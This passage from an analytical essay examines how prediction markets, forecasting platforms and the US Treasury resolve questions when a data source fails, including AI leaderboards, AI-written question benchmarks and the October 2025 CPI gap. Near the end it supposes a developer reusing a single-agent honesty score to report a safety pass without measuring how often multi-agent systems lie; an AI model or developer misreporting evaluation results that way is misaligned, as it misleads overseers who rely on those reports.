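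Kalshi could plausibly use the same discretion if a leaderboard disappeared and the contract had no rule for it. The last price is a reasonable summary of what traders believed, but settling at it rewards anyone who guesses that a freeze is coming and pushes the price in their favour just beforehand.

The choice of remedy can matter as much as the event. Suppose one trader paid 60 cents for a "Yes" contract on an AI leaderboard and another paid 40 cents for the "No" side. The price of "Yes" then fell to 26 cents, and the leaderboard closed for good. Their payouts would be:

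| Remedy | "Yes" holder gets | "No" holder gets |
|---|---|---|
| Resolve to "No", as in Polymarket's Arena score contract | 0 cents | 100 cents |
| "Unknown" in a UMA vote | 50 cents | 50 cents |
| Last traded price, as Kalshi used | 26 cents | 74 cents |
| Cancel all trades | 60 cents | 40 cents |

### Manifold's debate over "N/A"

Manifold cancels trades by resolving a market as "N/A". Its users usually resolve the markets they create, and moderators step in when a creator disappears. If it is unclear how the criteria apply, Manifold tells moderators to try to reach the creator first, even if that takes a couple of months. If that fails, three moderators can choose an answer if they all agree. Otherwise, they resolve the market as N/A.

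In *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?*, the user dreev gives several reasons why an N/A resolution does harm, although many users consider it harmless because everyone gets their money back. Cancelling the trades also takes back the profits of people who correctly predicted a price movement and sold long before the trouble began. If traders expect N/A, they have less reason to research the question.

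N/A can also help people cheat. In dreev's example, someone creates a market on whether aliens will arrive by Christmas and bets everything on "Yes". The creator wins if aliens come, and otherwise disputes whether the question meant extraterrestrials and then offers N/A as the fair compromise. A creator who had bet on a particular AI model to lead Arena could similarly use Arena's change of name to argue for N/A.

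dreev suggests resolving an unclear case to a probability, such as 75% "Yes". This works well when an event partly happened. It is harder to justify when a source has disappeared, because the event may clearly have happened or not, and the percentage would only measure the resolver's uncertainty about which.

According to dreev, N/A may still be the least unfair choice if the ambiguity was equally likely to arise whichever way the question turned out. This condition is a good test for failed sources. A government shutdown that stops a survey of AI use would usually meet it, since shutdowns have little to do with how many firms use AI. A benchmark that closes because models have nearly solved it would not, because its closure is most likely when AI is doing well. Resolving the question as N/A would then tend to deny credit to people who correctly forecast high scores.

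In the replies, one user resolves markets as N/A after unlikely events unrelated to the main question, but announces this in the rules beforehand, which dreev accepts. Another proposes a side market on whether the original will resolve as N/A, so that traders can insure themselves. Two others argue about a horse that dropped out of the 2023 Kentucky Derby on the morning of the race. One thinks a bet on it to win should be void, as is normal in racing, and the other thinks the answer is "No" because the horse didn't win. Traders would face the same argument if a developer withdrew the leading model from Arena the day before a contract closed.

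### The text or its purpose

Metaculus resolves questions by their written text whenever it can. If administrators depart from a reasonable reading of that text, a forecaster who studied the rules carefully can get a bad score. The forecasts are also less informative if forecasters interpreted the question differently. When real money is involved, a strict reading also limits what the people resolving the question can do once they know who stands to win.

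Even careful wording often fails to cover what happens. Kalshi had defined "perform" in some detail and still ended up using its discretion. A strict reading can also settle a question on something few people meant to forecast, as when an executive order that the president has signed counts as unsigned because the Federal Register published it a day late.

Those who favour following a question's purpose can point to cases where the literal reading is absurd. When MicroStrategy rebranded as Strategy, a Polymarket contract resolved on the basis that both names meant the same company. Polymarket's Arena contracts give the leaderboard's old web address. If that address stopped working while Arena carried on at its new one, a strictly literal reading could support the argument that the source was permanently unavailable and the score contract should resolve to "No", but hardly anyone would think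 that outcome fair.

But people agree much less readily about a question's purpose once money depends on the answer. Polymarket Guide compares two 2025 contracts that both allowed a consensus of credible reporting to settle the result. Reporting settled the contract on New York's Democratic mayoral primary without a dispute, but when someone challenged the proposed result for a motor race in Detroit, the people voting on the dispute insisted on official confirmation. Flexible rules also encourage behaviour that one Manifold user describes, where a trader spots an ambiguity, keeps quiet, bets on the side that pays more and demands an N/A resolution if the decision goes the other way.

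The two camps differ less in practice than in principle when a source fails. Metaculus compares its criteria to a contract, but it replaces a dead source with an equivalent because it assumes that the question's author cared about the truth. UMA's voters consider the "spirit" of a market, yet they have waited for the Federal Register when the White House website already had the count. If the text covers the failure, it should determine the outcome, even an unattractive one, because traders could have read it and priced it in. If it doesn't, resolving by the question's purpose is better than cancelling everything, provided that the possible substitutes agree.

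If possible replacement sources disagree, the question's purpose can't determine which one to use. Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI both try to measure which model is best, and a trader who bet on Anthropic would have a financial reason to prefer Artificial Analysis. An administrator could try to choose by method alone, without looking at the results, but anyone who follows AI closely enough to judge the methods probably already knows who leads each ranking.

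## How often questions fail, and what that does to scores and prices

Metaculus has historically dropped about 8% of its questions without an answer, according to Bosse and colleagues, who compared their own AI-written questions against that rate. At that rate, someone who forecasts on 50 questions a year can expect about four to produce no score. The effect on scores and prices may be large or very small, depending on what happens to the failed questions and whether sources fail more often when the answer would have been "Yes".

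### Three failures in a hundred

Bosse and colleagues at the company FutureSearch wanted a large set of questions for testing AI forecasters. Their AI agents drafted 14,073 questions from 2,500 news articles and company revenue forecasts. Other agents checked the drafts and removed nearly nine in ten. One check was whether the resolution source was 99% likely to exist when the question resolved. The remaining 1,499 questions were due to resolve between mid-October and the end of December 2025.

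An expert who checked 100 randomly chosen questions by hand found three that should have been annulled for lack of data. The government shutdown had interrupted one of them. The other two were flawed from the start, because the sources their rules allowed did not publish the required figure. So only one of the 100 questions had a source that failed after the question was written.

With three failures in 100, FutureSearch estimates a failure rate of 3.9% rather than 3% because the calculation starts by treating every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. This gives an average of (3 + 1) / (100 + 2) = 3.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.1% to 8.4%.

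If the true rate were 8%, a random sample of 100 questions would contain three or fewer failures only about 4% of the time. This is fairly good evidence that these questions fail less often than Metaculus's. It is weaker evidence that AI writes better questions, because FutureSearch's questions ran for about three months at most, while some of Metaculus's run for years. If 1% of sources fail every three months, 18% will have failed after five years, however well the questions were written.

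A sample this small is also weak evidence about why questions fail. Even if missing data caused only half of all failures, all three failures would have that cause one time in eight. The sample is almost no evidence about AI questions, since AI wasn't one of the 12 topics the researchers sorted their questions into. Checking all 1,499 questions would have taken the expert about 325 hours, at an average of 13 minutes each.

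### Other counts

*CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well language models write informative questions, provides a second estimate. Eight models each wrote one question for each of 293 Polymarket contracts. The answer had to arrive within about a month and give traders information about the contract. An AI resolver then looked for the answers in news articles, with instructions to declare a question unresolvable if the resolver was uncertain. It did so for 192 of the 2,344 questions, or 8.2%. The rate ranged from 4.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 14% for the older Llama 3.3 70B.

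The researchers looked at 50 of the failures. Half were due to missing data, which suggests that about 4% of all the questions failed for this reason, close to FutureSearch's three in 100. Another 32% concerned events that are hard to observe. For example, a question about whether at least two women would appear on *TIME* covers in a certain period is easy to resolve as "Yes" after two such covers, but resolving it as "No" requires checking every cover. In the remaining 18%, the event or the data came too late.

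These failures occurred even though the models had instructions to consider what would happen if a data source stopped publishing. But the resolver searched only news, so it probably failed to resolve some questions that a person could have answered from a live data page on the right day.

*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) reports that people dispute about 1.5% of the outcomes proposed on UMA, the system that settles most Polymarket contracts. This figure is not a failure rate, because a contract whose source has disappeared can settle without a dispute, and traders can dispute a clear result.

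| Questions | Rate | What the rate counts |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, historically | About 8% | Questions dropped without an answer |
| FutureSearch's AI-written questions | 3.9% (1.1% to 8.4%) | Questions that an expert would annul |
| CruxBench's AI-written questions | 8.2% | Questions that an AI resolver could not settle |
| Outcomes proposed on UMA | About 1.5% | Proposals that somebody disputed |

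There seems to be no public count of annulled AI questions. When Metaculus reviewed its record on AI, it included only questions that had resolved, 64 with yes-or-no answers and 88 with numerical ones. The crowd's average Brier score on the yes-or-no questions was 0.207, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50%.

If Metaculus had dropped 8% of its yes-or-no AI questions, the remaining 64 would have come from about 70. If the crowd had been badly wrong on the missing six, with an average score of 0.5, its overall score would have been 0.232, much closer to 0.25. If it had done very well on them, with an average of 0.05, its overall score would have been 0.194. AI questions probably fail more often than average because AI benchmarks often close or change, but this is only a guess.

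### Resolvers that always find an answer

FutureSearch's automated resolver annulled five of the 1,499 questions. The fourth agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5, made all five annulments. It saw only the 131 questions on which the first three agents, all running on Gemini 3 Pro, had disagreed. If those three agreed on an answer to a question with no usable source, the system would not catch the mistake.

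The system caught one of the three invalid questions in the expert's sample, but its real success rate was probably lower. If 3.9% of the 1,499 questions were invalid, it should have annulled about 58. It annulled five, so even if all five were correct, it would have caught only 9% of the invalid questions.

Bosse and colleagues attribute the lack of annulments to a bias in Gemini, but their instructions may have contributed. They asked for "True" or "False" and gave no separate option for annulment, which they mentioned only in the instructions for justifying the answer and listing its weaknesses. The CruxBench resolver, which had a separate option for unresolvable questions and a list of reasons to use it, marked questions unresolvable far more often.

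The choice of model mattered too. One question was whether the US Department of Transportation would list any of that year's street-safety grants on its website between mid-October and the end of December. Gemini opened the page in January, saw a "last updated" date within the period and gave an answer, although that date doesn't show what was on the page then. Opus, depending on its prompt, either recognised that it couldn't check or settled the question using copies from the period in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages.

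A resolver that cannot abstain can answer "No" simply because it found no evidence for "Yes", as happened in Kota's experiment. Three smaller or older models received the same search results, up to ten per question, for 1,189 Kalshi questions and had to answer "Yes" or "No". Their majority vote was right 82.9% of the time. One question was whether the S&P 500 share index would exceed 6,699.99 between March 2025 and January 2026. It did, but the search returned only forecasts from 2023 and 2024, and all three models answered "No" because they found no evidence that it had. They also wrongly agreed that the actor Glen Powell had not hosted *Saturday Night Live* that season, because the lists of hosts in their search results did not include him.

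Agreement between models is therefore weak protection against missing evidence. By my calculation from Kota's figures, the majority vote was wrong on 203 questions, and all three models agreed on 114 of those. A system that uses another model only when the first ones disagree, as FutureSearch's does, would have missed more than half of the errors.

Kota proposes that models decide only the questions on which they agree with high confidence, and that people decide the rest. The models would then decide 47% of the questions, with 97.9% accuracy. This division of work is sensible, though the models would still have got 12 of those 563 questions wrong. UMA's own AI resolver addresses the problem more directly because it can return "Too Early" when there is insufficient evidence.

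### How false answers distort a test of forecasters

A resolver that never annuls questions hurts the scores of the best forecasters most. Suppose that 30% of the events in a large set of questions happen, that 4% of the questions have no usable source regardless of the true answer, and that the resolver treats missing evidence as "No". It will then wrongly record 0.3 × 4% = 1.2% of all questions as "No".

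An excellent forecaster who gives 95% to every event that happens and 5% to every event that doesn't would have a Brier score of 0.0025 if every answer were recorded correctly. If 1.2% of answers are falsely recorded as "No", her score worsens to 0.988 × 0.0025 + 0.012 × 0.9025 = 0.0133, more than five times as high. A forecaster who knows only the base rate and always says 30% should score 0.21. The false answers improve his score slightly, to 0.205, because they reduce the number of recorded "Yes" answers, so the gap between the two forecasters narrows even though their forecasts haven't changed.

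False answers also change what a forecaster should say. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, work this out for the logarithmic score. They assume that true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100% and that a fraction η of the recorded answers is flipped at random. A forecaster who reports the true probabilities can then do better by raising every forecast below t to t, and lowering every forecast above 1 − t to 1 − t. The best cut-off is:

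t = 2η / (1 + 2η)

If 5% of the answers are flipped, the forecaster should never go below about 9% or above about 91%. The average gain is less than 1% of the score, but it rewards forecasters for hiding what they know about near-certain events. When a resolver's mistakes all lean towards "No", the best adjustment is to lower forecasts rather than pull them towards the middle.

On FutureSearch's 1,499 questions, Gemini 3 Pro had a Brier score of 0.134, GPT-5 had 0.149 and GPT-5 Mini had 0.155. The resolver's estimated error rate, counting both wrong answers and missed annulments, is 4.9%, or about 73 questions. GPT-5's 0.006 lead over GPT-5 Mini could come entirely from those 73 questions, if it scored about 0.12 better on them on average. Bosse and colleagues found GPT-5 ahead in 99.1% of random resamples of the questions, but resampling only tests whether the result depends on which questions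 were included and can't detect wrong answers.

Gemini's lead over GPT-5 looks safer, since explaining it would take an advantage of about 0.31 per wrongly resolved question. The lead is still worth checking because Gemini 3 Pro was both a forecaster and the main resolver. When a source is missing, a model that answers anyway may rely on what it finds plausible, and its own forecasts would probably agree with that answer more often than a rival's would.

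### The price of a contract whose source may vanish

Prediction markets face the same problem in advance, because traders have to price the chance that the source will close. Take a contract that pays $1 if an event happens. The event has probability p, the source has probability c of closing before it can settle the contract, and the two are independent. If v is the average payout after a closure, the fair price, ignoring fees and interest, is:

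price = (1 − c) × p + c × v

With p = 0.6 and c = 0.1, the first term is 0.54. The rest depends on the contract's rules:

| If the source closes | Average payout after closure | Fair price |
|---|---|---|
| The platform refunds the stakes | The price paid | $0.60 |
| The contract resolves to "No" | $0.00 | $0.54 |
| The platform uses a substitute that would say "Yes" 40% of the time | $0.40 | $0.58 |
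| The platform pays each side half | $0.50 | $0.59 |

If the market refunds trades when the source closes, a trader who paid x gets x back and neither gains nor loses. If the source stays open, the average profit is p − x. The overall average profit is (1 − c) × (p − x), which is zero when x equals p. With a refund, the chance of closure therefore doesn't affect the price, as long as closure is independent of the outcome.

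In the third case, the substitute is less likely than the original to produce a "Yes". It might be a ranking that lists fewer models and so could miss the one that reached the threshold. A substitute that always gave the same result as the original would restore the price to $0.60.

The highest and lowest prices in the table differ by six cents, entirely because the contracts have different rules. Someone who saw one contract at 60 cents and another at 54 could easily conclude, wrongly, that the two groups of traders disagreed about AI progress.

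Working out an event's probability from a price requires an estimate of c, the chance of closure. If a contract resolves to "No" on closure and trades at 54 cents, the event's probability is 0.54 / (1 − c), which is 57% if c is 5% and 68% if c is 20%. Traders rarely have good data on how often a particular leaderboard closes, so a price under this rule gives only a rough idea of the event's probability.

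### When closure depends on the answer

Independence is often a poor assumption for AI benchmarks, since maintainers tend to retire them when models are doing well.

Suppose the source closes in 20% of the cases where the event happens and in 5% of the cases where it doesn't. Out of 1,000 questions, each with a true probability of 60%:

| | Event happens | Event does not happen | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
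| All questions | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Source closes | 120 | 20 | 140 |
| Questions that survive | 480 | 380 | 860 |

Among the surviving questions, the event happened in 480 of 860 cases, or about 56%. A forecaster who correctly gave 60% to all 1,000 would look slightly overconfident, while one who said 56% would get a better score. In terms of odds, if the source closes in a share a of the "Yes" cases and a share b of the "No" cases:

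observed odds = true odds × (1 − a) / (1 − b)

Here the true odds are 1.5 and the multiplier is 0.80 / 0.95 = 0.84, which gives observed odds of 1.26. The multiplier is 1 whenever a and b are equal, so a platform could lose 30% of its questions without biasing the observed frequency if it lost equal shares of both kinds. In the example above, losing only 14% causes a four-point error because the shares are unequal.

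Refunds no longer keep the price equal to the event's probability, either. Because traders get their money back if the source closes, they price only the cases in which it stays open, and the fair price for an event with a 60% chance is 56 cents. If closure counts as "No", the fair price drops to 48 cents. It stays at 60 cents only if a reliable substitute source is used.

The bias can also go the other way. Many AI questions ask whether something will happen by a certain date. A platform can often record a "Yes" as soon as the event happens, but it needs a working source at the deadline to confirm a "No". Suppose the source has a 10% chance of closing during the year, and the closure and the event, if they happen, each come at a random time. The source then closes too early to confirm the answer in 5% of the "Yes" cases and 10% of the "No" cases. If the true share of "Yes" cases is 60%,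 the share among questions that can still be resolved is 61%.

The share of questions dropped limits the size of the bias, whatever the reason sources closed. If the true frequency of "Yes" is 60% and the platform drops 8% of its questions, the frequency among the remaining questions must lie between 56.5%, if every dropped question was a "Yes", and 65.2%, if every one was a "No". With FutureSearch's rate of 3.9%, the range is 58.4% to 62.4%. This may not matter much for a rough judgment of whether forecasters are well calibrated, but it matters a great deal when two forecasters are only a point or two apart.

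### Scoring only the questions that survive

Tests of AI forecasters often use old questions because new ones can take months to resolve. Paleka and colleagues argue that the way researchers choose these questions can distort the forecasters' measured skill. For example, a question from 2021 asked whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. She would have reached that age in 2026, so a test in 2025 could have included the question only if it had already resolved "No". A model that knew the date of the test could work this out without any forecasting. At least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset, and at least 10% in another, had resolved early and so revealed their answers in this way.

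Questions written after the fact can also miss sources that have disappeared. If a company shuts down in early 2025, journalists stop writing about it, so researchers who later generate questions from the news are unlikely to ask about its third-quarter revenue. Someone in 2024 could reasonably have asked that question, and the correct answer would have been zero. Similarly, a test built in 2026 from current leaderboards would leave out AI benchmarks that had closed, so it wouldn't measure whether a forecaster could foresee a closure.

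Some datasets deliberately remove failed questions. *FOReCAst* (2025), a benchmark built from Metaculus questions, includes only those with a definite resolution and at least 100 forecasts. Nobody can score a forecast without an answer, but the results then apply to popular questions whose sources remained usable. A model that does well on them may do worse on a new set, where nobody yet knows which sources will fail.

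Dropping questions can change an average score even when they are dropped for reasons unrelated to their answers. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster who always gives the correct base rate b has an expected Brier score of b × (1 − b). That is 0.25 for events with a 50% chance and 0.0475 for events with a 5% chance. On 50 questions of each kind, the average is 0.149. If half of the rare-event questions are dropped because their source disappears, the average rises to 0.183, and the forecaster looks about 23% worse. Two forecasters can therefore be compared fairly only on questions that both answered and that were not dropped for either.

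Paleka and colleagues recommend using only old questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test. This rule would exclude the question about the Queen, and it selects questions by their deadlines instead of their outcomes. It doesn't fully solve the problem of failed sources, because a source that was due to report by the test date may have closed before it did.

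CruxBench scores each question a model writes by how much the price of the related Polymarket contract moves when the answer becomes known. A question that can't be resolved scores zero and stays in the model's average. If such questions were dropped, a model could benefit from writing vague ones. Dropping them would have raised the average score by 16% for Llama 3.3 70B, which had the most failures, but by only 5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The penalty is fair here because the models wrote the questions and chose the sources. Forecasters who answer other people's questions don't have that control, and on a Brier scale a zero would be a perfect score.

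## How financial contracts handle an index that is not published

The US Treasury sells inflation-protected bonds (TIPS), whose value rises and falls with the Consumer Price Index (CPI), a monthly measure of prices from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Unlike a prediction market, which can refund its traders when a source fails, the Treasury can't cancel a bond it has already sold. It needs an index number for every payment date, so its rules for TIPS specify what happens if the CPI is late, revised, altered or discontinued.

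Far more money depends on these rules than on any contract about AI. In late October 2025, Bloomberg's *Traders in $7 Trillion Market Turn to Obscure Option to CPI Data* described investors studying untested, decades-old fallback clauses. A month later, the Treasury had to use its own fallback clause.

### The figures missing from October 2025

The US government shut down from 1 October to 12 November 2025. The Bureau of Labor Statistics recalled some staff to finish September's Consumer Price Index from prices it had already collected, but nobody surveyed October's prices. The bureau later published October values for a few component indexes that don't rely on surveys, according to its *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Consumer Price Index*. It never published the overall index, so there is no official US inflation rate for October 2025.

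The October employment figures were only partly lost. The unemployment rate comes from a survey of households, which did not take place that month. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2025) gives rates of 4.4% for September and 4.6% for November, with a dash for October. The number of jobs comes from a survey of employers. Some employers had sent in their figures electronically during the shutdown, and the bureau collected more afterwards. On 16 December it reported that the US had lost 105,000 jobs in October.

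A forecasting question about whether unemployment reached 4.5% in October will therefore never have an official answer. Averaging the rates for the neighbouring months, 4.4% and 4.6%, gives exactly 4.5%, which does not settle the question. Even the rise between those two months is within the sampling error and is not statistically significant.

The missing month also affects questions about longer periods. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Current Population Survey* explains that the bureau can't produce a fourth-quarter unemployment rate and that its 2025 average, which uses 11 months, is "not strictly comparable" with other years.

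### The Treasury's formula

The Treasury's rule is in the Code of Federal Regulations' *31 CFR Pt. 356, App. B* (2014). If the bureau has not reported a month's CPI by the end of the following month, the Treasury extends the previous month's index at the average pace of the last 12 months:

CPI(M) = CPI(M−1) × [CPI(M−1) / CPI(M−13)]^(1/12)

Here M is the missing month, M−1 is the month before it, and M−13 is the month a year before M−1. September's index was 324.800, about 3.01% higher than a year earlier. The twelfth root of 1.0301 is about 1.002475, so the formula gives 324.800 × 1.002475 = 325.604 for October.

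On 26 November, the Treasury announced its substitute for the October index in *Treasury Uses Index Contingency Provisions for Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities* (2025). It said it would keep the substitute even if the bureau later reported an actual figure. The substitute implies that prices rose 0.25% in October and 3.1% over the year, according to Tipswatch's *Synthetic calculation results in 0.25% inflation for October* (2025).

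For a gap of N months, the exponent becomes N/12. If November's CPI had also been missing, the formula would have given 326.41. The bureau's published figure was 324.122, as U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS) Ref CPI and Index Ratios for January 2026* (2025) shows, so the formula would have been 0.7% too high after only two months. One weakness of the formula is that it gives each month an equal share of the year's inflation, while TIPS use an index with no seasonal adjustment, which rises faster in some months than in others.

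### Who the substitute affected

The reference index for TIPS on the first day of a month is the CPI from three months earlier, and the Treasury interpolates for the days in between. October's index is therefore the reference for 1 January, and it affects the value of every TIPS from 2 December to 31 January.

NISA Investment Advisors' *TIPS Fallback Plan for First ever Missed CPI Report* (2025) tells investors that the October substitute "will not matter for any maturing security", and that two bonds maturing in January would have been affected only if November's CPI had been missing too. The Treasury's formula contradicts this. January TIPS mature on the 15th, and the reference index for 15 January is a weighted average of October's index (17/31) and November's (14/31). The substitute therefore had more than half the weight in the index that set those bonds' final value.

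For everyone else the effect was mostly temporary. By 1 February the reference index was November's CPI, which the bureau had measured, so the October substitute no longer affected it. Only people who bought, sold or received a payment during those two months kept any gain or loss from the substitute.

### Three estimates of one month

The bureau also needed October prices, because it calculates each month's index from the change since the month before. It used the last price it had collected for each item, a method called carry-forward. That was September's price for most goods and services, but April's for rents, which the bureau collects from each group of homes every six months.

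Carry-forward is known to bias an index downward when prices are rising. If rents rise by 0.3% a month, the index shows no increase for October and stays too low until the bureau returns to the same homes in April. The index then shows two months' increase, about 0.6%, at once.

The bureau kept the method anyway. It didn't want to add "last minute, unvetted judgment" that people might see as manipulation. It had also tested its software only for the existing rules, and a new method would have required public notice and a comment period. These are good reasons to accept a crude rule during a crisis and to look for a better one beforehand.

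Later, to work out its seasonal adjustments, the bureau filled the gap in a different way, with the geometric mean of the September and November values. If each method is applied to the whole index, the results for October are:

| Method | Index | Change from September | Change over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treasury formula | 325.604 | +0.25% | 3.1% |
| September's index repeated | 324.800 | 0 | about 2.9% |
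| Geometric mean of September and November | 324.461 | −0.10% | about 2.8% |

The last figure is probably too low, since carried-forward rents also held down November's index. Even so, the highest and lowest estimates differ by only 0.35%. For the bonds that matured on 15 January, using the lowest estimate instead of the Treasury's number would have changed the final value by about 0.2%, or $200 on a holding worth $100,000.

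The differences matter more when two contracts are meant to offset each other. In an inflation swap, one side pays a fixed rate and the other pays actual inflation, and an investor might use one to hedge a bond. If a $100 million bond used the highest estimate and the swap used the lowest, the hedge would be off by about $350,000. The International Swaps and Derivatives Association, a trade body, therefore recommended that firms use the Treasury's method for new swaps that needed an October figure, Mondo Visione reports. The recommendation was voluntary, and its main value was in letting everyone use the same number, whether or not it was the most accurate.

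### How prediction markets treated the same figures

Polymarket had a contract on annual inflation in October, to be settled by the bureau's October report. The rules in Struct's *Will annual inflation increase by 3.0% in October?* don't cover the case where that report isn't published. The last recorded trades priced 3.0%, September's rate, at 99.9 cents, so traders were evidently almost certain that Polymarket would reuse the last published rate. But every method in the table gives a rate other than 3.0%, and anyone who expected the Treasury's number to be the substitute would have bet on 3.1%.

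A contract on monthly inflation was handled the same way. Orrery's *Will monthly inflation increase by 0.5% or more in October?* shows that outcome resolved as "No", which is reasonable under any of the estimates. Orrery's *Will monthly inflation increase by 0.3% in October?* shows a price of 100 cents for 0.3%, which was September's increase. That price is much harder to defend for October, because the three estimates range from −0.1% to about 0.2%.

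Polymarket had written a fallback clause for employment figures. The contract in Struct's *Will the September 2025 unemployment rate be 4.4%?* uses the last available month if the data haven't appeared by the date the next month's data are due. The contract in Struct's *Will the US lose jobs in November?* has the same clause and another in case the bureau combined October and November.

The clause always produces an answer, but "the date when the next month's are due" can change. Suppose a contract with this clause had been on whether the US lost jobs in October. The bureau postponed its November report by more than a week and published the October and November figures together on 16 December. If the original due date counts, the October figure was late, and the contract resolves to "No" based on September, the latest month available, which was then reported as a gain of 119,000 jobs. If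 the new date counts, the October figure was on time, and the contract resolves to "Yes" because it showed a loss of 105,000 jobs.

Kalshi has more freedom because its *Position Accountability and Other Rulebook Changes* (2024) lets it postpone a contract's expiry until the data arrive or decide on a "fair payout allocation" between the two sides. Postponement would have worked well for October's job numbers, which were ten weeks away at most, but a split would have been the only option for the unemployment rate. Nobody can calculate a "fair" allocation in advance the way they could with the Treasury's index.

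Some Kalshi members had opposed an earlier change to its rules on missing data because the terms of some contracts, including the one on CPI, explicitly said that a lack of data meant "No". Kalshi replied that its approach would reduce uncertainty from events unrelated to inflation. Paying "No" because of a shutdown has nothing to do with prices, but a trader who had read the terms and bought "No" partly for that reason would lose something they had paid for. A platform can avoid this conflict by applying a new fallback only to contracts that open after it is announced.

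On Manifold, someone asked whether the October CPI would be released by the end of January. The rules, copied in Mantic's *CPI data released for October 2025?*, required at least some newly collected October data, not just interpolation. They were carefully drafted, but the bureau then obtained October data for its few non-survey indexes and published those indexes. Someone could argue that this met the rules, although most bettors surely had the overall inflation rate in mind.

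### When the index changes or ends

A missing month is only one of the problems that the Treasury's rules cover. Each has its own remedy:

| What happens to the CPI | What the Treasury does |
|---|---|
| The bureau revises a published figure | Keeps using the original figure |
| The bureau changes the base year | Keeps using the old base for as long as the bureau publishes it |
| A month is missing | Uses the formula, permanently |
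| The index is discontinued | Chooses an alternative index |
| The index is fundamentally altered, to investors' serious disadvantage | Chooses an alternative index |

The first two rules protect investors from changes unrelated to inflation. If an index at 300 is rebased to 100, a bond that switched to the new series without a conversion would lose two thirds of its value.

The last two rules are less exact, because they don't name the alternative index or give a formula for linking it to the old one. The Treasury must consult the bureau and announce its choice, and its decision is final. The Secretary of the Treasury also judges whether an alteration harms investors enough to require a replacement. This is a conflict of interest, because the Treasury owes the money and would pay less if a new method lowered measured inflation. An AI company that decides whether a changed test still supports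 its own safety threshold has a similar conflict. The Treasury at least has a reason to be fair, since it needs investors to keep buying its bonds.

### Which rules suit AI measures

The Treasury's formula works fairly well because consumer prices change slowly. When inflation averages 3% a year, a month with twice the average inflation raises prices by only half a percent. METR's time horizon grows by about 17% a month under the post-2023 trend in TH1.1. Extending that trend for six months would multiply the horizon by 2.6, while extending the older TH1 trend would multiply it by 2.1, so the choice of trend alone changes the result by more than 20%. The best horizon also jumps when companies release new models, so a smooth formula would be wrong in most months even if the trend were right.

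The formula works even less well for benchmark scores, because they have a maximum. If the best score doubled from 45% to 90% in a year and the next two months were missing, the formula would give 101%. No formula of this kind can settle who is first on a leaderboard, because the answer is a company, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, and companies can't be averaged.

A bad estimate also does less lasting harm to a bond than to a forecasting question, because later index values correct most of the error. When the bureau published November's index, most of the effect of October's substitute disappeared. If a question resolves only once, later data can't correct it, so a small error near the threshold can resolve it the wrong way.

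The timing and order of the Treasury's rules are easier to apply to AI forecasting questions than its arithmetic. The Treasury sets a date after which a figure counts as missing, which Polymarket's Arena contracts lack. It has separate rules for revised figures, missing figures and discontinued indexes. It also published its method long before anyone knew who would gain from it, so investors could calculate the October number themselves before the announcement. A question about an AI benchmark could use all of these features, with a named second source or a panel in place of the formula.

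The rule against replacing a substitute is useful for bets and bonds because people need to know that a payment is final, but it would be dangerous in a safety policy. If a company released a model because it passed a substitute test, and the original test later showed that the model was over the limit, the company should act on the later result.

Reusing the last available figure, as Polymarket does, is also a poor rule for safety tests. September's unemployment rate is a fair guess at October's because most people's jobs don't change in a month. But a new AI model may behave quite differently from the previous one, and the same model may behave quite differently in another mode. When xAI had no MASK score for the multi-agent version of Grok 4.20, it could have reused the single agent's 0.27 and reported a pass without measuring how often the agents lie when they work together.

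## How to write questions and thresholds that survive a failed source

The Treasury decided how to replace a missing price index years before one went missing. People who write forecasting questions or safety policies about AI can also decide in advance what to do if a source fails, usually in a few sentences. Metaculus recommends stating what happens if a question's assumptions fail, including when to annul the question. There seems to be no controlled comparison of questions with and without such rules, so the evidence for each practice comes mainly from failures it would have prevented.

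### What to settle before a question opens

The criteria should state whether the question is about the publisher's figure or about what that figure is meant to measure, because the two can differ widely. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays figures from Naam on work inside two AI companies. At an 80% success rate, models could handle tasks that take people about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on METR's chart were 41 and 33 times as long, or roughly six and nine hours. A question about whether AI can do a morning's office work could therefore resolve "Yes" from METR's chart and "No" from the companies' own records. If the writer chooses the publisher's figure, the question will resolve on that figure even if it is wrong.

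The criteria should also name the version, the setting, the column and the time of reading. On Metaculus, a version named only in the background text may not count, because administrators resolve questions from the criteria and use the background only in rare cases. Metaculus treats dates without a time zone as Coordinated Universal Time, so a deadline of midnight on 31 December passes at 4 p.m. in California. Exact names go out of date, but a writer can reduce this risk by adding that a new name or web address for the same ranking makes no difference.

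Someone should save a snapshot of the source when the question opens and another when it closes. The closing copy preserves the figure in case the source later recalculates it, as Arena did when it added old votes to its scores. Making the opening copy requires finding the figure first, which would probably have exposed the two questions in Bosse and colleagues' sample whose sources did not publish the required data. Snapshots take only minutes, but a picture of a page may not be enough. METR's interactive chart shows a model's details only when the reader hovers over its point, so a resolver should save the data file too.

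Naming backup sources in order prevents an argument over which to use if the main source closes. If the main source and a backup each have a 10% chance of closing, and the closures are independent, the chance of losing both is 1%. But independent backups are hard to find. Nguyen and Fithian's method could replace METR's page if the results stayed available, but it couldn't replace METR's testing. The Epoch Capabilities Index would continue if that testing ended, but its scores are not in hours. The writer should check on the day the question opens whether the backup gives the same answer as the main source. If it doesn't, the backup is better used as evidence for a panel than as an automatic replacement.

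A rule for changes of method has to cover corrections as well as new versions. METR (2026) warns that its results are becoming more sensitive to analysis choices as models approach the top of its task suite, so more corrections are likely in the range where forecasters have set their thresholds. Question writers can ignore everything published after a fixed reading time, or they can resolve on the first figure and change the resolution if the final figure differs, which Metaculus allows for questions such as election results. The second option gives forecasters quick feedback, but it works badly with real money because the winners may already have withdrawn their winnings.

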